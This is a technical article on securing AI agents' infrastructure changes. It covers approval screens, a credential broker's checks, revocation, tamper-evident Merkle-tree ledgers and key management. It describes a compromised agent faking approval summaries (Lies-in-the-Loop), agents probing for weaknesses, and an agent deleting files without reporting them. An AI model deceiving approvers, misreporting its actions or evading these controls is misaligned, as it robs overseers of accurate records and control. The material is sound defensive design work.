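A false description can deceive even an alert approver. In many coding agents, the agent itself writes the summary in the approval dialog. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes the Lies-in-the-Loop attack, in which a compromised agent shows a harmless description while a different action runs. It also proposes a defence, with a proof-of-concept prototype. The console in He and Yu's work shows the contract instead of the agent's summary, which avoids this attack, but an attacker who controls the console can still change what it displays.

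Attackers used a false screen to rob the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion. Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, which is meant to keep its keys offline. A program on the Ethereum blockchain controlled the wallet and required signatures from at least three people. Bybit's signers prepared and approved transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe.

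The attack began at Safe. According to a company statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the attackers compromised a developer's laptop and hijacked login sessions for Safe's AWS account, bypassing multi-factor authentication. Further analysis traced the break-in to 4 February, when the developer downloaded a malicious project. The attackers then altered the code of Safe's web page.

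*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the altered code did. The page worked normally for everyone except Bybit. On 21 February, when Bybit's signers began a routine transfer, the code saved a copy of their transaction and sent a different one to be signed. It then restored the original details beside the new signature.

The substituted transaction made the wallet run the attackers' program with full access to the wallet's stored data. The program's function was called "transfer", like an ordinary payment, but it overwrote the address of the code that controlled the wallet. From then on the wallet ran the attackers' code, and they emptied it. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that, according to an investigation, the malicious code on Safe's site disappeared two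 minutes after the theft.

The signers also had screens on the hardware devices that held their keys. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said that the web page showed the correct address and that he did not check the transaction on his device, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. Checking might not have been enough, since Rivas and colleagues show that such a device would have displayed mostly unreadable data or none of the details, depending on the model. The most important visible difference was an operation code of 1 instead of 0, and Bybit had legitimately signed a similar transaction with code 1 in January.

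In the Bybit theft, all the signatures were genuine, and the wallet checked them correctly. Requiring more signers would have added little protection if they all used the same Safe web page, because its false display could have misled them all. Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* notes that monitoring Safe's developer or web page was probably outside that system's scope.

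### Making approvals harder to fake

The most direct remedy is to give approvers a device that the console doesn't control, where they can read what they are signing. The device receives the contract, displays the port and address range from the exact bytes it will sign, and then signs those bytes. If the policy requires informed approval, the device and its display software are in the TCB, but the ordinary console can stay outside it. Rivas and colleagues recommend something similar for wallets and note that a readable display on the hardware can help even if an attacker has fully compromised the signer's laptop.

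This works only if the approver can read the contract. The format that Bybit's wallet used could label the main fields, but one held an encoded command that the device couldn't show in readable form. An execution contract shouldn't contain a field like that. An operation called "run script" would recreate the problem, because the approver would have to understand the script.

Removing unnecessary operations helps for the same reason. Bybit mostly needed to transfer funds, but its wallet could run any program that enough people had signed for. Rivas and colleagues argue that a simpler wallet, built only for transfers, could have shown readable requests and done without the operation the attackers used.

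They also suggest a separate service that checks transactions against fixed rules. Such a service inside Bybit couldn't have stopped the attack unless the wallet had also required its approval, because the attackers sent the signed transaction to the blockchain themselves and the wallet needed only the signatures to accept it. In a control plane, the admission service should evaluate the policy on the same contract that the humans signed, and the broker should accept nothing without the resulting certificate. A ban on opening port 22 to the internet then holds even if every approver has been tricked into signing a contract that opens it.

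Safe has since made its server reject a proposal if the signature doesn't match the transaction details. An admission service should make the same check, which needs no judgement. The check wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the page, because the page could submit a false transaction with a matching signature while still displaying the original. For the riskiest changes, at least one approver should therefore use a device with different display software, maintained by different people and updated separately. An attacker would then have to compromise both sets of software to show every approver the same false request.

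## Building the broker that holds the credentials

A signed certificate for port 443 has no effect until a program with access to the firewall acts on it. That program, the broker, must decide within a fraction of a second whether an approval that may be several minutes old still applies. The prototype of He and Yu's Sovereign Execution Broker, from June 2026, is about 4,200 lines of code. A careful reader could inspect all of it, but the prototype relies on a database and cloud software that are far larger.

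### Eight checks before a change

The agent's software sends the broker a certificate and a request. In this design the certificate also includes a nonce, a value that the broker accepts only once. The request repeats the contract's identifier and the nonce, and states the operation, target and parameters that the agent wants. The broker makes the change only if every part of this predicate is true:

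V = Φ_sig ∧ Φ_match ∧ Φ_time ∧ Φ_policy ∧ Φ_rev ∧ Φ_drift ∧ Φ_replay ∧ Scopeable

Suppose the admission service signs the firewall certificate at 14:00 and the agent presents it at 14:04. (The times and version numbers are invented.) The eight parts correspond to eight checks:

1. Signature: the admission service's signature is genuine.
2. Contract match: the request and the certificate have the same identifier and nonce, and both specify port 443, the range 10.0.0.0/16 and the group sg-01. A request for port 22 would fail here.
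3. Validity time: the certificate runs until 14:10, so the request is in time.
4. Policy version: the certificate and the active policy are both at version 12.
5. Revocation epoch: the certificate's epoch and the current epoch are both 7.
6. Drift: the firewall and the network around it are as they were at approval.
7. Nonce: nobody has used this certificate before.
8. Scope: AWS can limit a credential to adding incoming rules to sg-01, and the broker's proxy can check the port and the range.

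All eight pass, so the broker obtains a short-lived credential and adds the rule. It then signs an outcome record, including a hash of the firewall's new state if available.

Suppose that at 14:02 a network engineer decommissions the subnet that uses 10.0.0.0/16, an example from He and Yu. The first five checks still pass because none of them involves the state of the network, but the drift check fails. The broker signs a decision record that names the failed check and creates no credential. The agent can propose the change again, and the admission service will then evaluate it on current evidence.

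The broker should handle two fields in the request more carefully than the predicate does. The formal version takes the time for the third check from the request, so an agent could backdate a request to use an expired certificate. The broker should use its own clock instead. The request also names its caller, but the predicate doesn't use that name, so anyone who copies a certificate can present it. They could trigger only the approved change, but they could choose when it happens within the validity period.

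*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses the second problem in a design from October. Trusted controllers approve requests, and a separate gateway, which does the broker's job, carries them out. The gateway accepts a permission only from the caller it was issued to, and it confirms that caller's identity independently.

### Deciding what counts as drift

He and Yu define the drift check as

Φ_drift = Distance(Project(E), Project(S)) ≤ ε

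E is the state of the target recorded at approval, and S is its state now. Project keeps only the facts about each state that matter to the contract, Distance measures how much those facts differ between E and S, and ε is the largest difference the policy allows. The owner has to choose Project, Distance and ε for each kind of operation.

For the firewall request, Project might keep only the rules in sg-01 and whether the subnet exists. If someone attaches the payroll database to sg-01 after the approval, neither fact changes, so the check passes and the broker opens port 443 on the database. Project should also keep the list of machines sg-01 protects. A missing fact can let a dangerous change through, so the definition of Project belongs in the TCB.

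Keeping too many facts blocks legitimate work. With ε set to zero, the prototype rejected every request whose target had changed at all, even if the only change was to a firewall group's description. It rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload for this reason. Most owners could safely ignore changes to descriptions, but ignoring changes to tags is not always safe because AWS access rules can depend on tags.

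Even when the broker checks the right facts, the target can change just after the broker reads its state. On AWS, the broker must then create a credential, which takes about 50 milliseconds, and the state AWS reports may already be out of date. KedgeFlow sorts operations into three levels by how well they close this gap between the check and the change. At level A, the target checks the condition and makes the change in one indivisible step. At level B, the gateway checks just before sending the request, so the target can still change in between. At level C, the gateway can only observe the effect afterwards.

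By this classification, the Sovereign Execution Broker's drift check is at level B. To reach level A, the broker needs support from the target. For example, the broker can send the version number of the resource it inspected, and the target can reject the change if that number is no longer current. This works only if every program that can modify the resource follows the same procedure.

### Using a certificate only once

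Without a nonce, an agent could present the same certificate twice. Adding the same firewall rule again may be harmless, but running a contract to add two servers twice would add four. The prototype writes each contract identifier and nonce to a PostgreSQL database that refuses duplicates. If two copies of a request reach different replicas of the broker at the same moment, only one can reserve the nonce.

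The broker should make this reservation after it checks the signature and contract, and must make it before it creates a credential or contacts the target. In He and Yu's account, the prototype makes the reservation when a request arrives, before those checks. Anyone who copied a certificate could then use it up by sending it with the wrong port.

A nonce identifies one certificate, so it does not stop the admission service from issuing a second certificate for the same change, which an agent might request because the first is about to expire. In KedgeFlow, replacement permissions share a single-use allowance, and once the gateway claims it, all of them stop working. When He and Yu made 6,560 simultaneous attempts to claim 82 allowances, exactly one attempt succeeded for each. The test used three database processes on one workstation and did not include crashes or lost network connections.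 The allowance doesn't help if the admission service treats a repeated request as a new job and creates a separate allowance for it.

Crashes are the hardest case for any single-use permission. If the broker stops after reserving the nonce but before contacting AWS, nothing has changed in AWS. If it stops after sending the request but before receiving the reply, the rule may or may not exist, and a broker that then retries could make the change twice.

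The Sovereign Execution Broker attaches an idempotency token to its request, a value computed from the contract identifier and the nonce. A target that supports these tokens detects a repeated request and does not perform it twice. After a crash, the broker uses the token to check with the target whether the change happened. If it can't find out, the broker treats the certificate as used, and the agent has to apply for a new one.

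He and Yu caused 50 crashes. In the 25 that came before the call to the target, no change took place. In the other 25, the broker recorded every outcome correctly and made no duplicate changes. These results apply to targets that support the tokens or some other reliable way to look up an outcome.

KedgeFlow also covers replies that are lost without a crash. In one test, a simulated target made the change and then returned an error. The gateway recorded the outcome as unknown, still counted the allowance as used, and refused the agent's second attempt. This is the safe response, but the owner still has to resolve the unknown outcome. Before approving a replacement request, the admission service needs evidence from the target about what happened, and it must allow for the first request taking effect late.

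### Creating the credential

Once all the checks pass, the broker asks the target's identity service for a temporary credential limited to this job. On AWS, the agent's software sends the change to the broker's proxy, which uses the credential on the agent's behalf, so the agent never receives it.

The credential lasts much longer than the job. AWS sets a minimum duration of 900 seconds (15 minutes) for sessions of this kind, so a single-use certificate produces a credential that can be reused for at least that long.

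He and Yu report requesting Kubernetes tokens that last 60 seconds. They call these projected tokens, which normally means tokens that Kubernetes places in a container's files. Kubernetes' *Projected Volumes* says such tokens must last at least 600 seconds. The prototype instead requests tokens directly from the token service. Kubernetes' *KEP-1205* (2019), the design document for that service, warns that the service may return a different lifetime from the one requested. The broker should therefore check each token's expiry time and refuse to use any token that lasts longer than the policy allows.

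### What the theorem covers

He and Yu state the broker's guarantee as a theorem. An untrusted agent cannot change the target unless the request matches a valid certificate that is unexpired, unrevoked and unused. The target must also be within the contract's drift limit, and the target or a mandatory proxy must be able to enforce the contract's scope. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. No agent, and no software wrapped around an agent, has standing credentials for production changes.
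2. The target accepts production changes only from the broker's role and the sessions that the broker starts.
3. The broker's runtime, the admission service's signing key, the revocation service, the broker's ledger and the target's access controls are all trustworthy.
4. The target or a mandatory proxy really does enforce every limit that the scope check counts as enforceable.
5. Break-glass identities are separate from the agents' path and share no credentials with agents.

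The proof supposes that an improper change got through and considers each way it could have happened. In each case, a check would have blocked the change or an assumption rules it out. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the theorem is most useful as a list of conditions the owner has to ensure.

The list is incomplete. According to the theorem, the target has not drifted too far, but He and Yu count observations of the target among the things that may be wrong, because cloud services can report old information. The broker can therefore guarantee only that the state it observed was within the limit. The word "unrevoked" needs a similar qualification. The prototype updates its local copy of the revocation epoch every five seconds, so it can accept a certificate for a few seconds after an operator revokes it.

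The theorem also does not guarantee that the approved action is safe. If the admission service approves a harmful contract, the broker carries it out. To demonstrate this, He and Yu gave KedgeFlow a deliberately permissive policy. The gateway wrongly removed a server from service, and every check passed.

### What the tests measured

He and Yu ran the prototype on AWS and on a Kubernetes cluster hosted there. They tested it with nine groups of 1,000 security cases, and no improper change got through. The groups covered changes without a certificate, requests that didn't match the certificate, reused nonces, old policy versions, old revocation epochs, loss of contact with the revocation service, malformed certificates, a changed subnet, and forbidden parameters. When the broker lost contact with the revocation service, it began rejecting requests once its copy of the epoch was five seconds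 old.

He and Yu designed each group of 1,000 cases to trigger a check that they had already written, so the lack of escapes doesn't establish a low escape rate for real attacks. If the cases were a random sample of real attacks of that type, zero escapes would put the true rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But a thousand certificates with bad signatures mostly exercise the same few lines of code. The results are good evidence that the checks work as intended, but they don't show how often attacks that nobody thought to include would escape. The nine groups contain no stolen session credentials, for instance, and no changes made between the drift check and the call to the target.

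The experiment also does not show how much safer the broker is than a simpler system. He and Yu timed several alternatives, including a proxy with fixed policy rules that added about 8 milliseconds, but did not report their escape rates.

The broker's median overhead was 28.2 milliseconds on Kubernetes and 136.9 on AWS:

| Step | Kubernetes (ms) | AWS (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, parsing and contract match | 0.25 | 0.28 |
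| Nonce reservation | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Reading the target's state to check for drift | 12.10 | 85.30 |
| Credential minting | 12.10 | 46.70 |
| Ledger write | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| Total | 28.20 | 136.90 |

The broker spends almost all of its time waiting for the target, so faster cryptography would make no practical difference. It handled up to 820 requests a second on Kubernetes and 240 on AWS, where AWS then began throttling credential requests. Either rate is ample for firewall changes.

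Some of the timings are inconsistent. The paper's conclusion gives the AWS overhead as about 195 milliseconds instead of 136.9. Credential minting on AWS takes 46.7 milliseconds in the tables but 105.2 in the text. These two discrepancies probably have the same cause, because replacing 46.7 with 105.2 in the table above raises the total to 195.4. The higher figures may come from an earlier set of measurements. In a separate test of the individual steps, a ledger write also takes 3.5 milliseconds, well above either figure in the breakdown.

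The steps also add up exactly to the totals, which separately measured medians rarely do, so He and Yu may have calculated some of these figures instead of measuring them. The practical conclusion still holds, because an agent that waits minutes for human approval can wait another fifth of a second, but these doubts are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers when planning capacity.

### The revocation gap

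An operator who suspects an attack advances the revocation epoch. In He and Yu's tests, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average to start rejecting old certificates, and 5.2 seconds at most. But rejecting certificates does not affect credentials that the broker has already issued.

In the worst case, the operator advances the epoch and the broker accepts an old certificate 5.2 seconds later, just before it receives the update. It then mints a 900-second AWS credential. If that credential leaks, an attacker can use it until 905.2 seconds after the revocation, slightly over 15 minutes. On Kubernetes, a leaked token would be usable until about 65 seconds after the revocation if it really lasts 60 seconds, and about ten minutes if the 600-second minimum applies.

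The attacker is limited to the credential's scope, but that scope may be wider than the contract. In the firewall example, only the proxy checks the port and the address range, so an attacker who sends the credential straight to AWS could open port 22 to the whole internet. The owner should use one of the AWS network conditions that He and Yu mention to make AWS reject this credential unless the call comes from the proxy's network. Without that condition, AWS is not enforcing the port limit, and the theorem's fourth assumption is false.

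For risky changes, the broker can remove the first few seconds of the gap by querying the revocation service for the current epoch each time instead of using its local copy. This raised the median time for that check only from 0.03 to 2.4 milliseconds. Frequent queries could strain the service in a large deployment, which worries He and Yu, but high-risk changes are usually a small share of the total.

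The operator has to act at AWS to shorten the remaining 15 minutes. AWS checks a session's permissions on every request, so a new rule can disable a credential before it expires. The procedure in AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* denies all access to sessions of a role that began before the operator acted or within about 30 seconds afterwards. That margin also covers the 5.2 seconds in which the broker might still issue a credential. But the procedure also stops the role's current sessions that are doing legitimate work.

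The operator can instead block one session by name, as AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains. If the broker names each session after its certificate, the operator can find the right one in the ledger. The block may take a few minutes to reach all of AWS, so it shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it. The owner should rehearse the procedure, because advancing the epoch alone can make people wrongly think all access has ended.

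Another approach is to make a stolen credential useless to the thief. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that ties each token to the identity of one program, so the token does not work for any other. Revoking a token also revokes the tokens derived from it, which is more selective than advancing an epoch for everyone. Silverlock ties tokens to a secret key held outside the model, and each request must include proof that the sender holds that key. In the standard Silverlock cites, the proof covers the address and type of a request but not its contents, so something else has to check the port number. Neither method helps if the attacker controls the program that legitimately holds the token.

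### If an attacker controls the broker

An attacker who takes over the broker can skip all eight checks. The attacker doesn't need to forge a certificate, because AWS never receives certificates, only requests from a session in a role that is allowed to change the firewall. The attacker can also sign false outcome records. The theorem no longer applies, because its third assumption has failed. Only the limits of the broker's permissions, and any restrictions imposed on them from outside the broker, now limit the damage.

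One way to reduce those permissions is to split them among several brokers, such as one for firewalls, one for databases and one for Kubernetes. Each would have its own role, signing key and machine, so an attacker who controlled the firewall broker could not delete a database. If two brokers cover the same resources, both could accept the same certificate unless they share their nonce records or each certificate names the broker it is for. KedgeFlow takes the second approach, and in a test its gateway refused a permission meant for another gateway.

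Running several brokers gives attackers more machines to target, and the owner has to keep them all patched and available. It also does little to protect against a flaw in their shared code, because an attacker who can exploit one broker can probably exploit the others. Separate brokers help most against a stolen credential or a break-in at a single machine.

Permission ceilings set outside the broker limit the damage from either kind of attack. The broker itself supplies the session policy that narrows each credential and the session tags that identify the certificate, so an attacker who controls the broker can omit the policy and invent the tags. But according to AWS, a session policy can only narrow what a role's own policy allows. A compromised broker therefore cannot exceed the role's policy, provided it has no permission to edit that policy or switch to a more powerful role.

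Suppose an owner has 40 firewall groups and gives one broker a role that can only add incoming rules to ten of them. An attacker who controls that broker can't delete rules or change the other 30 groups, but can open any port on those ten because the proxy that checks ports is part of the broker. Ten narrower roles, one for each group, would make no difference if the same broker could use all of them.

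Silverlock sets a ceiling on permissions for each task instead of each broker. When a task starts, Silverlock's access engine grants only the permissions that both the task's template and the initiating person's authority allow. Later steps can only reduce these permissions. This ceiling could be much tighter than a role that must cover every task, but it contains a compromised broker only if the target or another independent component enforces it. Silverlock's tool and network checks are not fully independent, because both depend on the same policy and task state.

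On Kubernetes, the owner can add a check of the certificate that doesn't depend on the broker. The prototype's admission webhook looks for the certificate's identifier in the broker's ledger, where a compromised broker could write a false entry. If the webhook instead verified the admission service's signature and compared the contract with the actual change, an attacker in control of the broker could make only changes that somebody had approved. The webhook would also need its own record of used nonces to stop the attacker from repeating an approved change. The broker must not be able to disable or replace the webhook, and the two should run on separate machines.

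KedgeFlow gives its controllers the power to approve changes and its gateway the power to carry them out. An attacker who takes over the controllers can approve a harmful change, but has no credentials for the target and must send the change through the gateway. An uncompromised gateway still records the change and cannot exceed its own permissions. The earlier admission service and broker by He and Yu have the same division. KedgeFlow specifies the interface between the two sides in more detail and adds a second check of current authority after the gateway obtains a credential.

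This helps much less if the gateway itself is compromised. The attacker can't sign an approval but doesn't need one, because the gateway can use the target's credentials directly. He and Yu therefore keep the gateway in the TCB, and none of their 12 attack scenarios involves a compromised gateway.

KedgeFlow has a separate credential broker, which issues the gateway a credential restricted to the target. An owner could make the broker verify the approval and the claimed allowance itself before issuing anything. A compromised gateway could then obtain credentials only for targets with an approved change pending. How much it could do with them would still depend on how narrowly the target can restrict each credential. For sg-01, the attacker could still choose the port.

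For most owners, the ceilings are the place to start, because every broker needs a role with a policy attached, and making that policy narrow requires no new software. Separate brokers are worth the extra upkeep where a single role would cover resources as different as firewalls and payroll data. The brokers and the ceilings should have different administrators, as should the policy and the target's own limits.

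## Keeping a ledger that can be checked

Narrow roles and separate brokers limit the damage from an attack, but the owner still needs the ledger to find out what happened. The broker also reads the ledger during normal operation to see whether an agent has already used a certificate. A fault in this check can let an agent use the same certificate twice.

### Evidence and live state

He and Yu's Sovereign Execution Broker keeps both kinds of data in one PostgreSQL database. Two tables hold signed records of the broker's decisions and of what happened at the target. A third lists the nonces the broker has reserved, and its rows are unsigned.

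An attacker who deletes a row from the nonce table can reuse the corresponding certificate until it expires. The signed record of the first use is still in the database, but the broker doesn't check it before acting. An attacker could also do harm by adding a row, because the prototype's Kubernetes webhook checks the same database for evidence that the broker approved a change. The nonce table therefore belongs in the TCB for the certificate guarantee, while the signed records matter only to the records guarantee.

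Evidence may have to last for years, but investigators can check it long after the event. The nonce table has to be correct when the broker reads it, because discovering a deleted row the next day doesn't undo a second change made with the same certificate. The broker no longer needs a nonce once its certificate has expired. It makes sense to keep the evidence and the nonces in separate databases with different administrators. The broker's account should be able to add nonces but not delete them, and a separate job can remove the expired ones.

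### Signed rows, hash chains and Merkle trees

A signature on a row reveals any change to that row, but not the row's deletion. Suppose the ledger has three outcome records: the broker opened port 443, opened port 22, and closed port 443. If an attacker deletes the record for port 22, the other two signatures are still valid, because each covers only its own row. The prototype identifies records by UUIDs, which are not consecutive, so the deletion leaves no gap in the numbering either. The nonce table would still show that somebody used a third certificate, but the attacker can delete the row there too.

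A hash chain links each entry to the ones before it. If Xᵢ is entry number i, the ledger computes

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined together. Removing the port 22 record changes every later value in the chain. If the broker signs each value, an attacker without its key can't repair the chain.

The drawback is that to confirm an entry belongs to the chain, a reader needs every entry between it and a value the reader already trusts. Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that checking a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million would require sending 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB.

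They used a Merkle tree to reduce this to about 3 KB. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same structure. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) describes it as a binary tree in which every node above the bottom row is a hash of its children. The bottom row contains the hashes of the entries, so the single hash at the top, the root, depends on all of them.

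An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. To check entry 6 in a ledger of eight entries, a reader starts with the entry and the signed root. The ledger supplies three hashes: one for entry 5, one for entries 7 and 8 together, and one for entries 1 to 4. The reader hashes entry 6, combines the result with each of these in order, and compares the final value with the root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A ledger with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

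A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. In Crosby and Wallach's example, a ledger grows from three entries to seven. It sends the reader five hashes, which cover entries 1 and 2 together, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5 and 6 together, and entry 7. The reader computes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match the signed roots, nobody has altered the first three entries. For a million entries, their method needs at most about 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes.

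| Tampering | Signed rows | Signed hash chain | Merkle tree with signed roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an entry | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Removing an entry from the middle | Missed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Removing the latest entries | Missed | Revealed if somebody else has a later value | Revealed if somebody else has a later root |
| Rewriting the history with the signing key | Missed | Revealed if somebody else has an old value | Revealed if somebody else has an old root |

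Checking the tree takes little enough work to do often, which matters because neither the tree nor the chain protects a ledger that nobody checks. The tree doesn't reveal anything that the chain would miss.

### Proving that a list is complete

An investigator may ask for every change that exposed a port to the internet. Inclusion proofs show that each change on the resulting list is genuine, but the ledger's operator could have left one out.

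Crosby and Wallach solve this by adding labels to the tree. The program that writes an entry can flag it as important, and every node above a flagged entry is also flagged. The hashes cover the flags, so changing a flag changes the root. To answer the investigator, the ledger returns all the flagged entries and a single hash for each branch without a flag. The investigator recomputes the root and confirms that every omitted branch is unflagged. A label can also be a number. If each node carried the highest risk score below it, an auditor could request every change that scored above 8 and verify that the list was complete.

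The owner has to choose the labels when creating the log, and the broker has to apply them correctly. The same technique lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that no others were deleted. For personal data that must be deleted sooner, Zhang suggests encrypting entries and destroying the key, which leaves the hashes intact.

### Different histories for different readers

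Someone who controls the ledger and its signing key can keep two versions of the ledger. Suppose such an insider opens port 22 and records the change in the security team's version but not in the auditors'. Both groups still receive valid inclusion proofs, and their consistency proofs are also valid because each version grows only at the end.

The deception fails when the two groups compare roots, because no consistency proof can connect the two versions. According to IETF's *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, an earlier draft of the Certificate Transparency standard, this comparison means readers don't have to trust a log blindly. In Crosby and Wallach's design, programs that add entries pass the signed roots they receive to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. The operator can also publish the roots where everyone sees the same copy, such as in a newspaper.

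A control plane can use witnesses, outside organisations that each keep the latest root they have accepted. When the ledger produces a new root, a witness asks for a consistency proof between the old root and the new one, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Witnesses receive only hashes and the number of entries, so they don't learn the owner's firewall rules.

If readers accept only roots that two of three witnesses have signed, any two conflicting histories must share at least one witness. An honest witness won't sign both, so the operator has to corrupt one. If readers require three of four signatures, the operator has to corrupt two witnesses, and the system still works with one offline.

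Witnesses can't protect entries added since they last signed a root. If they sign one every minute, the operator can still drop or change up to a minute of entries.

### Two prototypes compared

He and Yu's Sovereign Assurance Boundary paper calls for an "append-only cryptographic log" and lists cryptographic chains among its protections, but the tables published for their later broker have no column linking one record to another. Zhang's kernel for personal computers does use a Merkle tree.

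| | He and Yu's broker | Zhang's kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Signed rows | Merkle tree |
| Who performs the action | The broker | The agent, which then reports it |
| Refused requests | A signed record that names the failed check | No entry |
| Deleted entry | Signature checks miss it | A check against an earlier root reveals it |
| Record of used nonces | Yes | No |
| Outside witnesses | None | None yet, although the kernel exports signed roots |

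Zhang tested the tree by adding five entries and then editing the third directly in the database. The edited entry's hash no longer matched, and the inclusion proof failed against the original root. An attacker with full control of the machine could have replaced the root too, so the owner needs to keep a copy of the original root elsewhere.

At 10,000 entries, each of Zhang's proofs was only 448 bytes but took about 19 milliseconds to generate. The kernel loads every hash in the tree to produce one proof or add one entry, which made a planned test with 100,000 entries impractical. The slowness comes from this implementation, not from Merkle trees in general. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, in a test with 80 million entries.

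He and Yu's broker gives better evidence of what an agent did, because the program that writes the record also performs the action. Zhang's kernel records what an agent claims to have done. When an agent runs a command, it submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output, and the kernel checks only their format. An agent that deletes a file and never reports it leaves no gap in the tree. This also weakens human approval. The submission must already include the exit code, so a person who rejects the command may be rejecting something the agent has already done.

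Refused requests are worth recording because they can show that an agent is probing for weaknesses. Zhang omits them, arguing that every attempt uses up some of the agent's budget, which limits probing. But in the paper's sequence of steps, the kernel rejects a forbidden target before it deducts anything from the budget, so the budget doesn't limit these attempts. An owner would do better to put He and Yu's records, including the refusals, into a Merkle tree with outside witnesses.

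### Recording before acting

The broker can't change the firewall and write to the ledger in a single step, because the firewall and the ledger are separate systems. If it changes the firewall first and crashes before writing, the ledger has no entry for the change. If it writes first and crashes before changing the firewall, the ledger has an entry for a change that never happened. The second failure is better, because somebody can see the extra entry and investigate.

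The broker should first write a signed intent record to the ledger, containing the certificate, the exact call it will make and the idempotency token. It should make the call only after the ledger confirms that this record is stored, and then write the outcome. After a crash, the broker can use the token to resolve any intent that has no outcome.

The prototype's nonce reservation does part of this job, because it comes before the action and the recovery procedure uses it to find unfinished requests. But the row contains only the contract's identifier, the nonce and the time, so by itself it doesn't show whether the broker called the target. He and Yu also label the later ledger write as asynchronous in their measurements, which suggests that the broker may continue before the database has stored the outcome.

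An intent record would add one more database write. Like the nonce reservation, that write should account for only a small part of the broker's delay.

Writing the outcome can also fail, and by then the port is already open, so the broker can no longer refuse the request. It should keep retrying the write and accept no new requests for that target until the write succeeds. For the riskiest changes, the broker can also wait for witnesses to sign a root that covers the intent record before making the change. A witness can then tell if anyone erases the attempt, even somebody who controls the ledger.

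### Restoring the ledger from a backup

He and Yu list backups among the ledger's protections, but restoring one can make used certificates work again. Suppose the database's last backup is from 14:00 and events unfold as follows:

- 14:01: the admission service signs a certificate to open port 443, valid until 14:20.
- 14:04: the broker uses the certificate and opens the port.
- 14:07: an engineer finds that the open port exposes an unpatched service, and closes it.
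- 14:10: the database fails, and an operator restores the 14:00 backup.
- 14:13: the agent presents the same certificate again.

The certificate is genuine and hasn't expired, and the policy version and revocation epoch haven't changed. The drift check passes because the engineer returned the firewall to its state at approval. The restored database has no record of the nonce, so the broker reopens the port. The target might recognise the repeated idempotency token, but only if it supports such tokens and keeps them long enough.

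To prevent this, the operator should advance the revocation epoch before the broker resumes work. Agents with unused certificates will then have to apply again. Each copy of the broker should confirm that it has the new epoch before it accepts requests.

The epoch counter must not come from the same backup. Suppose an operator had advanced it from 7 to 8 at 14:05. The restored counter would read 7, and advancing it would produce 8 again, so certificates that agents obtained and used between 14:05 and 14:10 would still work. The owner should store the counter separately, or set it higher than any number the system has used.

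Another option is to keep the broker stopped until every certificate issued before the failure has expired. If none lasts more than 20 minutes, the broker can safely restart at 14:30. The same problem can arise when a standby database takes over, even if no backup is restored. If the standby was two seconds behind, it lacks the last two seconds of nonces.

The restored ledger has also lost ten minutes of evidence. A witness that holds a root from 14:09 will refuse to sign the next root, because a legitimate restore looks the same to it as an attack that removes the latest entries. The owner should try to recover the missing entries from another copy. If that fails, the owner can start a new tree whose first entry gives the last witnessed root and explains the break.

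### Changes that the ledger cannot show

If someone changes the firewall through a forgotten administrator account, the broker doesn't record the change, so every proof remains valid. A compromised broker can also write false entries, and the Merkle tree will preserve them. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to keep an attacker who captures a machine from reading log entries written before the break-in or changing them undetected. The method doesn't protect entries written after the break-in.

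The owner can look for unrecorded changes by comparing the ledger with the target's own log. Every change to sg-01 in the cloud provider's log should match an outcome record, and every successful outcome should match a logged change. Matching them is easier if the broker names each session after its certificate. A logged change with no outcome record means somebody bypassed the broker, the broker failed to record its work, or somebody removed the outcome record. The broker must not be able to edit the target's log. The comparison can't find changes that the target doesn't log, such as commands sent through the kubelet's own interface on Kubernetes.

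## Managing the keys

Comparing the ledger with the cloud provider's log can reveal changes that bypassed the broker, but not changes that a thief requests with a forged certificate, because the broker accepts the certificate, makes the changes and records them as usual.

The admission service creates each signature with its private key, and the broker checks it with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures and need not be secret. Anyone who copies the private key can produce signatures indistinguishable from the admission service's own.

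The published designs mostly assume that nobody steals the keys. He and Yu's proof requires that the admission service's key has not been stolen, and Muruaga's threat model excludes attacks on key management. He and Yu also warn that compromising the signing keys, the ledger or the broker would invalidate all of their design's security properties. That warning is too pessimistic for most of the keys, because each one gives a thief different powers.

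### An inventory of keys

Revision 5 of the key-management guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, covers key inventories. An inventory is most useful if it also includes a plan for responding to the theft of each key.

| Key | What a thief could do | What would still hold | How the owner might notice | How to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission service | Forge a certificate for any change | Limits on the broker's role, and bans set at the target | The broker receives a certificate that the admission service never logged | Make every broker reject the old public key |
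| Broker, for signing records | Write false records, given access to the ledger | The certificate guarantee | Records disagree with the target's log | Replace the key and recheck recent records |
| Broker, for logging in to the cloud | Make any change its role permits, without a certificate | Limits on that role, and bans set at the target | The target logs changes that have no outcome record | Disable the login and end its sessions |
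| Policy releases | Sign a policy that permits everything | Bans set at the target | A signed release that nobody reviewed | Reject the key, issue a clean release and recheck recent certificates |
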